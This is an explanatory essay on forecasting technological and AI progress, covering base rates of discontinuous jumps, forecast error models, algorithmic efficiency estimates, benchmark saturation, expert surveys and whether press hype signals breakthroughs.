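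Nuño Sempere, who had earlier studied jumps in ship size, tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. The list included aviation, radar, condoms and roller coasters. After reading about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, he judged that 19 had jumped at some point, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, which gave him a base rate of 24% for big jumps.

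His 24% is lower than the 32% from the hand-picked trends, but his yearly rate is higher. Leaving out printing, he found that the first big jump came an average of 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. For technologies that had a big jump, that is a rate of about 1% a year, compared with 0.2% for the AI Impacts trends that had a large, clear one. Multiplying the 1% by his 24% gives roughly 0.25% a year for any technology on the list, two and a half times the AI Impacts average.

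His sample was fairer, but his test was looser because he did not require performance data. He also admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many. He guessed that a third of his big jumps would count as large and clear in a closer study, which gave a rate of about 0.1% a year, the same as the AI Impacts average. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because his guess of a third is close to the 32% found by the study he was checking.

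One of the study's researchers replied that the two percentages describe different stages of the same search. Sempere's 24% estimated the share of all technologies that look like promising candidates, while the 32% was the share of promising trends that turned out to have a large, clear jump. The study had already examined seven of the likely jumps on Sempere's list, and three had passed its tests. Applying that proportion to his 24% gives about 10% of technologies with a large, clear jump somewhere in their history.

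The researcher also objected that some of Sempere's entries, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. If each of 20 trends in a broad field has a 2% chance of containing a jump, the chance that at least one does is 33%. Sempere split his list into broad and narrow entries and found big jumps in 24% of each group. Fifty entries are too few to rule out a modest difference.

For AI, Sempere raised the chance of a large, clear jump to 30%, or about 2% a year, but said the adjustment was not principled. Another participant in the discussion accepted 24% for a jump at some point in a field's history, but put the chance much lower for a jump at one particular moment, such as when AI first reaches roughly human ability. The chance is also lower when a forecast has a deadline. At 1% a year, for example, the chance of a jump in the next five years is about 5%.

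### Can a change of metric create or remove a jump?

Critics of this research object that the answer depends on what one measures. With enough hindsight and enough variables, a researcher can nearly always find a smooth curve behind a dramatic event, and can also find a jump in a field that is progressing steadily.

Nuclear weapons are an extreme example. In 2014 dollars, the explosive energy of a ton of TNT cost about $10,000 from TNT itself and about $17,000 from the first atomic bombs, or $111,000 including development. The 7,000-year jump disappears when progress is measured by cost, though the TNT figure covers only the explosive, not the rest of the bomb.

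AI Impacts replies that an important new technology should also improve some broader measure that people already had. For example, an AI system that transformed the economy should change how well people can turn resources into profit. This makes it harder to pick a flattering metric, because an advance that shows up in only one narrow measure probably matters less.

The investigation also found that some kinds of metric jump much more often than others. Sixteen trends measured one feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and had 73 jumps of ten years or more in total. Another six came closer to measuring how well the product did its job, and had two jumps, neither large. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests this is because people search hard for improvements in the results they care about most, and find many small ones.

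The smoother metric is still not the right one for every decision. An official planning a city's defence in 1945 needed to know how much destruction one aircraft could carry, which had risen enormously even if the cost per ton had not fallen. Choosing the metric to fit the decision, before looking at the data, is the best protection against picking one that suits a preferred answer. Fame is a poor substitute for measuring progress against its trend. Penicillin caused no jump off the trend in American syphilis deaths, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, did not put error rates ten years ahead of theirs.

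### How far an ordinary trend strays

Even a field that never jumps will miss its forecasts by some amount. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured that amount for the costs of 53 technologies. They placed themselves at past dates, extended the trend using only earlier data and compared the forecast with what happened. Their model works with the logarithm of cost, so that equal steps mean equal percentage changes:

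this year's value = last year's value + average yearly change + this year's shock

A good or bad year permanently moves the starting point for the next, so errors build up. Let K be the typical size of a yearly shock, and suppose the forecaster estimates the average change from m past changes. It follows from the model that

typical error after t years = K × √(t + t²/m)

The first term under the root comes from future shocks and the second from misjudging the average change. With ten past changes, the typical error is about 1.05K after one year and 4.5K after ten. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, which makes long-range errors larger than this.

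The cost trends of some of the 53 technologies changed, but not by enough or often enough to make forecasting useless. Farmer and Lafond used the record of all 53 to estimate only about a 5% chance that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They studied costs, not performance, which may be less regular.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on how much of a product manufacturers have made with forecasts based on how many years have passed. The two methods' errors usually had the same direction and a similar size, so production records add little warning that a technology is about to leave its trend.

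### Telling a jump from noise

The same method can test a single surprising result. Here are nine years of invented scores for a field that improves by a roughly constant number of points.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 20 | 23 | 24 | 26 | 30 | 30 | 32 | 35 | 36 |

1. The eight yearly gains average 2 points, so the forecast for year 10 is 38.
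2. The gains scatter around their average with a standard deviation of about 1.3, which serves as K.
3. The typical error of the forecast is 1.3 × √(1 + 1/8), or about 1.4 points.
4. With so few gains to learn from, a range that should hold the next score 95% of the time extends about 2.4 typical errors either way. It runs from about 35 to 41.

Suppose the year 10 score is 41. The gain of 5 points is the biggest so far, but the score is still within the range, so the forecaster has little reason to change her mind. A score of 48 would give her more reason, because it is 10 points above the forecast, or about seven typical errors. Yet by the AI Impacts formula it is a jump of only (48 − 36) ÷ 2 − 1, or 5 years. A ten-year jump would require a score of 58.

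In a slow field, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake. If scores had risen by only 0.2 points a year with the same scatter, a gain of 2.2 points would count as a ten-year jump, even though it would be well within that scatter. A forecaster therefore needs to check both how many years of progress a result represents and how far it falls outside the usual scatter.

She should also check whether the test has changed, as it did for chess in 2008, ideally by running an older system on the new version. If the score falls from 48 back to 40 the next year, the reading of 48 was probably faulty. If it goes to 50, the jump was real but the old pace has returned, and if it reaches 54 and then 60 the year after, the slope may have changed as well. Anyone who watches many fields needs a stricter standard, since two or three out of every 100 steady metrics will exceed the top of a 95% range each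 year by chance.

### Steps instead of an S-curve

This test works badly if a technology normally improves in steps. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) found that a step model predicted progress better than S-curves or steady exponential growth, using 804 yearly observations of 25 technologies in six markets. In the step model, performance stays still for an irregular time and then rises by an irregular amount. In the S-curve, which is how many managers picture progress, performance improves slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off as the technology nears its limits.

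They found that technologies with long average waits between steps still made large ones, and that steps became smaller and waits longer as more technologies competed in the same market. A flat stretch is therefore weak evidence that a technology has reached its limit. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting did not improve for almost twenty years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, which improved every few years. A substantial improvement then put gas-discharge lighting back in front.

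Such a step can look like a jump to someone who examines only the quiet years. Suppose a metric moves in steps but averages a gain of 2 points a year over the long run, and it rises by 12 points after six flat years. The flat years alone can't explain the rise. At the long-run rate, however, 12 points is six years of progress, so the technology is 12 ÷ 2 − 6 = 0 years ahead of its trend and has only caught up.

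## How fast have AI subfields moved, and could their researchers tell?

The history of ships and telegraphs is only a rough guide to progress in AI, but AI has its own performance records, which go back half a century in some subfields. Researchers have also estimated how far their own subfields had come, and some of those estimates are now old enough to compare with what happened.

### Measured rates up to 2023

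Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected records from logic problems, games, factoring, physics simulation, optimization and machine learning. These are some of the rates she found:

| Task | Rate of improvement |
|---|---|
| Satisfiability (deciding whether a logical formula can be true) | 5% to 15% a year in competitions |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year for four decades |
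| Go | About one stone of handicap a year for three decades |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year for two decades |
| Mixed integer programming (choosing the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) | Some programs doubled in speed every year |
| Machine learning | Steeply shrinking gains in percentage accuracy |

For these tasks, better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as faster computers did, and progress was fairly smooth from year to year. The figures stop in 2013, and AI Impacts notes that machine learning has moved faster since then.

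The apparent slowdown in machine learning may partly come from the choice of units, as with crop yields. Grace points out that an extra percentage point of accuracy probably adds more to the usefulness of translation software at 90% accuracy than at 30%.

She also warns that people notice fast-moving problems more readily, so her rates are probably higher than typical ones. The satisfiability competitions, which chose their problems before anyone knew how the programs would do, found much slower progress than surveys that picked problems afterwards. Mixed integer programming also attracted attention because it had improved so much. Its yearly doubling looks less typical beside a later comparison by Koch and colleagues, described in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. That comparison found that better algorithms made mixed integer programming solvers 50 times faster between about 2001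 and 2020, or about 23% a year. This figure leaves out the biggest advance, which was that newer solvers could handle many problems the old ones could not solve.

In another study from the same review, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran satisfiability programs from 2019 on computers from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so twenty years of better algorithms had helped about as much as twenty years of better hardware. But when Sherry and Thompson examined more than 100 families of algorithms, they found that many had stagnated and only 30% to 43% had improved faster than hardware on problems of moderate size.

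To compare AI subfields with one another, researchers often use algorithmic efficiency. If the computation needed for a fixed result halves every h months, then

yearly gain in efficiency = 2^(12 ÷ h)

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated that the computation needed to classify images halved every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Their 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, or 8-fold to 1.4-fold a year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated a threefold yearly gain for language models between 2012 and 2023, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold.

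These figures depend on the method. Hernandez and Brown retrained published image classifiers and found that the computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or 1.7-fold a year. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated 2.5-fold a year on the same image dataset. Their interval includes the lower figure, so the two studies don't contradict each other, but a forecaster who used only one would be too sure of the rate.

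### Late-2025 estimates

Estimates for recent language models are higher and even less certain.

| Source | What it measures | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Best models | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Matching what earlier models could do | 16-fold to 60-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI | All training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

To get the first figure, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, had to separate better methods from more computation. They compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models. Developers had trained each family by the same methods, so differences within a family came from computation. On average, multiplying training computation by e (about 2.7) raised a model's capability score by 0.168 units. The best models were improving by 0.297 units a year beyond what their extra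 computation could explain. To get that gain from computation alone, developers would have had to multiply it every year by

e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate depends heavily on which model family is used. Llama 2 gives about 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1, in which extra computation helped less, gives about 20-fold. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

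The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) instead measures how fast the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls. For each level, the paper finds the models that reached it with the least computation so far and fits a line through them. The median line gives a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted toward some levels gives 60-fold. The forecast for the following year is 20-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

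Matching an existing model can take much less computation than building the first one of its kind. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one. It kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and needed 3% of the computation. But someone had to train the larger model first, so such savings overstate the speed of progress at the frontier.

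The same essay describes lines of this kind that rest on a handful of models and imply gains as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Its best guess for all training is a tenfold gain a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, even though the two models have fairly similar designs. Better training data may explain much of the difference, in which case people have been crediting algorithms with gains that came from choosing, cleaning and writing text.

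A smooth yearly average can also hide a few large changes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reconstructs a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency by 2023. The switch from an older kind of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, accounts for 352-fold. A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from accounts for another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total:

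log(352 × 3.7) ÷ log(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Two inventions helped more as developers used more computation, so their effect could look like years of steady discovery. The estimates behind this are rough because they extrapolate from experiments on small models across about five orders of magnitude in computation. If they are broadly right, a forecaster who attributes the trend to a steady flow of new ideas is wrong about its cause and may not notice when it is about to stop.

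### How long hard benchmarks lasted

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best AI system scored about 5% on it in July 2025, when it had 50 problems. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the benchmark *saturated*, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish good systems.

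The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The corrections can explain only a little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a score of 5% would have meant solving only about 9% of the others.

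ARC-AGI-3 is the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When it was released in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing long tasks. Only the 62.7% is comparable with the earlier scores. After six months, the benchmark was either saturated or still had more than a third of its points left, depending on the harness.

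The first ARC test, from the same series, lasted longer. François Chollet published it in 2019, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026.

These cases can't be used to calculate the average lifetime of a benchmark, because people write about benchmarks when AI systems beat them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems learn from experience and which AI had not mastered in July 2026. A fair average would also include every unbeaten benchmark, counted for as long as it has lasted so far, as Bergal did with unsolved conjectures.

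A very low score is also a poor guide to how long a benchmark will last. If the best system scores 1%, the improvement needed might be small or enormous. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the hardest benchmarks were still far beyond the best models, but warned that they were probably overestimating the difficulty of the newest ones because almost every model scored near the bottom. FrontierMath Tier 4, one of the benchmarks in their study, lasted less than another year.

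AI systems can saturate a benchmark without being able to do the work it was supposed to represent. Astra beat FrontierMath Tier 4, whose answers were already known, but solved only 3% of the open Erdős problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. Developers also train models for the skills that benchmarks measure. As Grace noted in 2013, people care about qualities that are hard to measure, and those may improve more slowly.

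The benchmark itself can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix problems in real software. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of its problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. Leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Scores alone don't reliably measure progress, because bad tests lower them and familiar problems raise them.

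### The change of slope in 2024

Individual benchmarks saturate so quickly that the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better guide to long trends. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it. Each model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

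Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so its capability is 2 units above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 3 units harder than the easy one. If a new model scores 73% on the hard benchmark, it is 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty and 4 units above the old model, even though the two models were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores to fit 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale in this way.

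They fitted two straight lines to the best models' scores and found that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.352 units a year to 0.689. On the index's published scale, the pace rose from about 8 points a year to 15, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. The faster pace has roughly continued. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and Astra scored 167 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a gain of about 16 points a year.

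In late 2024 the change was harder to see. Ho and colleagues extended the trend using only the data available at the start of September 2024, and slightly underestimated the following year's progress. In simulated data with a realistic amount of noise, their method usually took two or three months to detect a doubling of pace. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that had none. Even if it caught every real doubling, the likelihood ratio of an alarm would be only 1 ÷ 0.38, or 2.6. An alarm would then raise a forecaster's probability that the pace had doubled from 20% to about 40%.

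Other data support the change in 2024. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that growth in this measure accelerated by 40% in October 2024. This evidence is only partly independent because it concerns many of the same models.

Of the four metrics that Epoch AI examined in April 2026, only WeirdML V2 did not show the acceleration. It tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, with five attempts and no outside tools. Developers may not have trained models for such conditions, or the roughly one year of earlier data may have been too little to show a change reliably. The other three metrics depend mostly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers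 can give models huge amounts of practice. Subfields without such checks may still be moving at their old pace.

Progress may have sped up again since then. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

### What researchers thought of their own subfields

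Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, began asking researchers in 2012 how far their subfields had come in twenty years, as a share of the distance from where they started to human-level ability. He asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, researchers could have drawn its boundaries around whatever had worked. About 15 experts answered, most of them in conversation at conferences. Hanson's own guess, given in *AI Progress Estimate*, was 5% to 10% for research on probability.

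AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. The last column below assumes that the pace stays the same.

| Year | Subfield | Share of distance covered in 20 years | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Analogical reasoning | 5% | 380 |
| 2012 | Knowledge representation | 10% | 180 |
| 2013 | Natural language processing | 20% | 80 |
| 2014 | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
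| 2016 | Language | 10% | 180 |
| 2016 | Robotics | 5% | 380 |
| 2017 | Explanations that humans understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

The calculation is

years left = years worked × (1 − share covered) ÷ share covered

In 2013, Claire Cardie estimated that her subfield, language processing, had covered 20% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that rate, the rest would take 20 × 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 80 years, and language processing would reach human level in 2093. Three years later, Henry Kautz estimated 10%, which implies 2196. The estimates differ by a factor of two, but the dates are more than a century apart because the extrapolation is very sensitive to the estimate when the percentage is small.

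At Cardie's pace of one percentage point a year, language processing would be 33% of the way to human level in 2026. For some demanding uses of language, AI is much further along. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and raised donations nearly three times as effectively as professional canvassers. In 2014 Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, told Hanson that AI still had far to go on deeper question answering. In mathematics, at least, AI can now answer questions that few people could, as Astra's results on FrontierMath show.

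This comparison covers only persuasion and hard mathematics questions written in ordinary language. A researcher in 1993 would also have included other uses of language, such as following a conversation in a noisy room or translating languages with few written texts, so nobody can say exactly what share of Cardie's distance remains. But results this strong would be hard to explain so early if progress had stayed at one point a year.

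Language is also an easy case to choose in hindsight. It turned out to be among the fastest-moving subfields, so its forecast was more likely than most to look too slow. Scoring Hanson's experts fairly would require checking every subfield on his list, including those that have barely moved.

### Why newcomers expected faster progress

In 2016 AI Impacts and academic colleagues put similar questions to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) used 107 answers. Extending each person's estimate of progress at a constant pace put the median arrival of human-level AI 36 years after 2020, compared with 372 years for Hanson's experts.

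Much of the difference seems to come from experience, since Hanson had asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfields.

| Time in the subfield | People | Median years from 2020 to human level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

(The last group is part of the one above it.) AI Impacts considers two explanations. Progress may have sped up, so newcomers would have seen only the fast years. Or newcomers may have overestimated how important recent progress was.

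A hypothetical subfield shows how much of the gap acceleration could explain. Suppose human level is 100 points, and the subfield was at 0 twenty years ago, 6 five years ago, and 16 now. A researcher who has worked there for twenty years has seen it gain 0.8 points a year and expects the remaining 84 points to take 105 years. A researcher who arrived five years ago has seen it gain 2 points a year and expects 42 years. Both are right about the progress they have seen. The newcomer's forecast will be right if the recent pace continues, but if progress slows to its earlier 0.4 points a year, the remaining points will take 210 years and both forecasts will have been too short.

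Some evidence suggests that progress had sped up. In the 2016 survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 10% thought it had been faster in the first. Several of Hanson's later respondents also noticed an acceleration, some only in the previous few years. But recent work is easier to remember, so researchers might report an acceleration even if the pace had been steady.

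Grace and colleagues asked researchers directly when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and found no significant link between seniority and the dates given. This counts against the explanation that newcomers were simply more optimistic about AI, since they should then have given earlier dates. The evidence is not decisive, because seniority was measured from the start of a researcher's doctorate, not from the year she entered her subfield, and because people can be optimistic about their own subfield without being optimistic about AI as a whole.

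A third possibility is that people find the question hard and choose a modest percentage, whatever period it covers. The survey took place in 2016, so dates 24 and 142 years after 2020 were 28 and 146 years away. Someone with five years in a subfield whose answer implied the earlier date must have said that the subfield had covered about 15% of the distance in that time. Someone with twenty years whose answer implied the later date must have said about 12%. If those careers are roughly typical, the two groups gave nearly the same percentage for periods that differed by a factor of four. Real acceleration could produce this pattern, but so could a habit of answering between 10% and 20%.

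Events since 2016 suggest that progress has accelerated, at least in programming, mathematics and some uses of language. They don't show that newcomers had already detected this, because most of the measured change came in 2024. The most experienced group had only eight people, so its figure of 142 years could have been quite different in another sample.

The wording of a forecasting question can affect the answer more than who answers it. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked directly gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years. Another group, asked a logically similar question about automating every occupation, gave even odds at 122 years. Answers from researchers who described machine learning as a whole implied human-level performance in 32 years, compared with 44 for those who described a narrower subfield. If human-level machine learning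 requires human-level performance in each of its parts, the whole should not get there first. The extrapolated median for all respondents, 2056, happened to match the median answer to the direct question, but with framing effects this large, the match is weak evidence that the date is right.

### How experts' benchmark forecasts turned out

Benchmarks are a fairer test of expert judgment because forecasts of next year's scores can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute collects such forecasts from AI experts and from *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), it concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

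Forecast errors on different benchmarks are not independent, because the same models are tested on all of them. One unexpected improvement in training can therefore make many forecasts too low at once. Developers also work hard to raise benchmark scores, so an expert who underestimates those scores could still be right about how soon AI will do ordinary work.

Like the experts' forecasts, Ho and colleagues' straight-line forecast from 2024 was too low. It missed only slightly, so the recent trend is a reasonable starting point for a benchmark forecast. Someone who expects slower progress should have a particular reason, such as a coming shortage of computing power.

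### What base rate should a forecaster use?

Older data suggest that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year, while recent estimates centre on six- to tenfold. The choice of rate makes a large difference when forecasting, for example, how soon a capability will become widely affordable if that requires cutting its training computation to a hundredth of today's level.

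| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until training needs a hundredth of the computation |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | 2.0 |
| 50-fold | 1.2 |

Epoch AI's 80% range of 2 to 50 therefore allows anything from about 14 months to more than six years.

For general capability, 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a better rate to forecast from than the long-run average, because the faster pace has lasted for more than two years. A system 30 points above today's best would then be two years away, or nearly four if progress returned to 8 points a year. The starting score is also uncertain. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, Google's leading model in November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 15 points a year, that interval covers five and a half months of progress.

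Forecasts that translate an index into practical ability are even less certain. Ho and colleagues extended their trend to October 2028 and calculated that the best models would then have a time horizon of 17 weeks. Their 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 30 weeks, assuming the trend doesn't change again.

Forecasters should not apply either rate to a subfield where computers can't check the answers or where progress depends on slowly collecting data from the physical world. The subfield's own record is a better guide in those cases, even if it is short. If the only evidence is what its researchers say, a forecaster can ask them how much of their progress came in the last five years, then extrapolate once from that recent pace and once from the pace over their whole careers. In the invented subfield above, this gives a range of 42 to 105 years.

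## Does press attention signal a coming jump in capability?

Most people learn that a field is progressing from the news rather than from its benchmark scores or its researchers. A surge in press attention can be evidence that a breakthrough is near, but it is usually weak evidence, because journalists respond to many things besides better performance.

### What brings a field into the news

Press coverage of public demonstrations tracks progress more closely than most other coverage does. Deep Blue had to play well to beat Kasparov in front of the world's press. But companies can also stage demonstrations. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study of how ChatGPT became famous, reviews research on theatrical product launches and on promotional videos for air taxis. A company can film a single air taxi years before it can sell tickets. A demonstration is more convincing if outsiders can repeat it,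 as anyone could with ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022. Even then, the coverage comes after the advance that a forecaster wanted to predict.

A large funding round shows what investors expect. They may have seen a laboratory's private results or heard a persuasive pitch when capital was easy to raise. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that AGI has attracted so much investment partly because its promises are vague and too far in the future to check. His paper is a theoretical critique based on statements by AGI's promoters, so it can't show how much of the money came from hype.

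Company announcements are a poorer guide, since a company can make one whenever it likes. In *Generative AI is getting kicked off its pedestal*, Goldman (2024) recalls that messages about generative AI began to clutter her inbox in late summer 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The publicity came first in this case, but publicists also pitch products that fail. *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024) describes businesses that added "AI" to their names to raise their share prices. According to Axios' *Generative AI's hype explosion* (2023), the CES trade show in January 2023 listed 579 exhibitors under AI, more than twice as many as under the metaverse, cryptocurrency and blockchain combined. The new AI products included baby bassinets and bird feeders.

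Famous people can draw press coverage to a field whether or not they work in it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) quotes a 2015 New York Times article about dangers of AI that worried Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, who had both become famous for other work.

Coverage also leads to more coverage. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) describes how public interest in language models led news outlets to publish explanations of how the models work, predictions of what they will do next and articles about their effect on jobs. One popular product can thus lead to hundreds of articles without any further progress.

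Technology that works can drop out of the news. Wilson lists early search engines, spam filters and software that reads printed text as successes of language research that now get little credit. He also cites the computer scientist James Hendler, who argued that AI researchers of the 1980s "disowned" expert systems (programs that apply specialists' knowledge) even though industry was using them successfully.

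### How much should a surge in coverage change a forecast?

Suppose that 5% of research fields will have a breakthrough within five years. Coverage surges beforehand in 80% of those fields, and it also surges in 40% of the others. These numbers are invented. Out of 1,000 fields, 50 will have a breakthrough, and 40 of those get a surge in coverage. So do 380 of the other 950. The chance of a breakthrough in a field with a surge is therefore

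40 ÷ (40 + 380) ≈ 9.5%

The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 40, or 2, so a surge nearly doubles the chance of a breakthrough. More than nine out of ten fields with a surge will still have no breakthrough in those five years. With these numbers, the absence of a surge is slightly stronger evidence against a breakthrough than a surge is for one. Only 10 of the 580 fields without a surge will have a breakthrough, so the chance falls from 5% to 1.7%.

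For a surge in coverage to raise the chance of a breakthrough from 5% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would have to be 19. If coverage still surged before 80% of breakthroughs, it could surge in only about 4% of other fields, so journalists would have to be remarkably selective. A historical estimate of the 80% should also count only articles that appeared before each breakthrough, because later ones are easier to find but useless for prediction.

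A single event often produces several apparent signals. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Axios reported that AI had far more listings at a trade show than cryptocurrency, had overtaken it in web searches and was attracting heavy investment. A forecaster would be right to raise the odds of a jump in capability for each signal only if it adds information that the others don't. If journalists, investors and experts are all reacting to the same product launch, a forecaster who doubles the odds for a surge in coverage, again for a surge in investment and again for experts' growing optimism is counting that launch three times.

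In practice, the signals may partly overlap. Suppose that among fields with a surge in coverage, investment also surges in 90% of those near a breakthrough and 80% of the rest. The surge in investment then multiplies the odds of being near a breakthrough by only 90 ÷ 80, or 1.125. If the experts' forecasts multiply the odds by the same amount, the three signals together give about a 12% chance that the field is near a breakthrough.

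| What the forecaster knows | Odds | Chance of a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 5 to 95 | 5% |
| Surge in coverage | 10 to 95 | 9.5% |
| Three signals that all repeat one event | 10 to 95 | 9.5% |
| Three signals that mostly overlap | 12.7 to 95 | 12% |
| Three independent signals | 40 to 95 | 30% |

### Tests of the hype cycle

Many companies use the *hype cycle*, which Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, introduced in 1995, to interpret attention. In this model, early publicity raises expectations of a new technology to an inflated peak. When products disappoint, interest falls into a "trough of disillusionment". It then recovers as people learn what the technology is good for, and adoption spreads. Gartner publishes yearly charts that place current technologies along this curve.

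If technologies reliably followed the hype cycle, we could expect disappointment after a peak in attention and recovery after a trough. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for this pattern in Gartner's own databases of technologies and found inconsistencies in the reports. They still thought hype worth studying, but proposed looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of how technologies develop.

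Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of Gartner's charts in Machine Learning Times' *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). He found that few technologies had passed through a recognizable cycle, and that Gartner had failed to identify early most of the important technologies adopted since 2000. His firm, Icon Ventures, wrote in its summary, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, that the predictions held up "Not that well". Gartner did better with generative AI, which it put on its chart in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. But if its charts are a fair record of what the industry was discussing, the 80% in the invented example is too high, and a surge in attention is weaker evidence than the example suggests.

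The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) followed breakthrough technologies over time and estimated that perhaps a fifth go from excitement through a trough of despondency to wide use. Many others become widely used without a trough. Of the technologies that fall into one, about six in ten never recover, so a trough is a poor reason to expect a revival.

Dahlen (2025) says in a blog post that 31% of technologies at the peak eventually reach mainstream adoption, after an average of seven years or more. To judge whether a peak is a good or a bad sign, a forecaster would also need the adoption rate among technologies that never reached one. If that rate were also 31%, a peak would not be evidence either way.

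The most recent test covers only generative AI. In *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026) used public data on venture capital, new startups, website traffic, Google searches and worldwide media coverage to check Gartner's judgment that interest and investment were starting to decline. Media attention fluctuated, but the indicators showed strong growth overall and no trough, according to *Has the AI hype peaked?*, an account from Esade, the business school where one of the three works.

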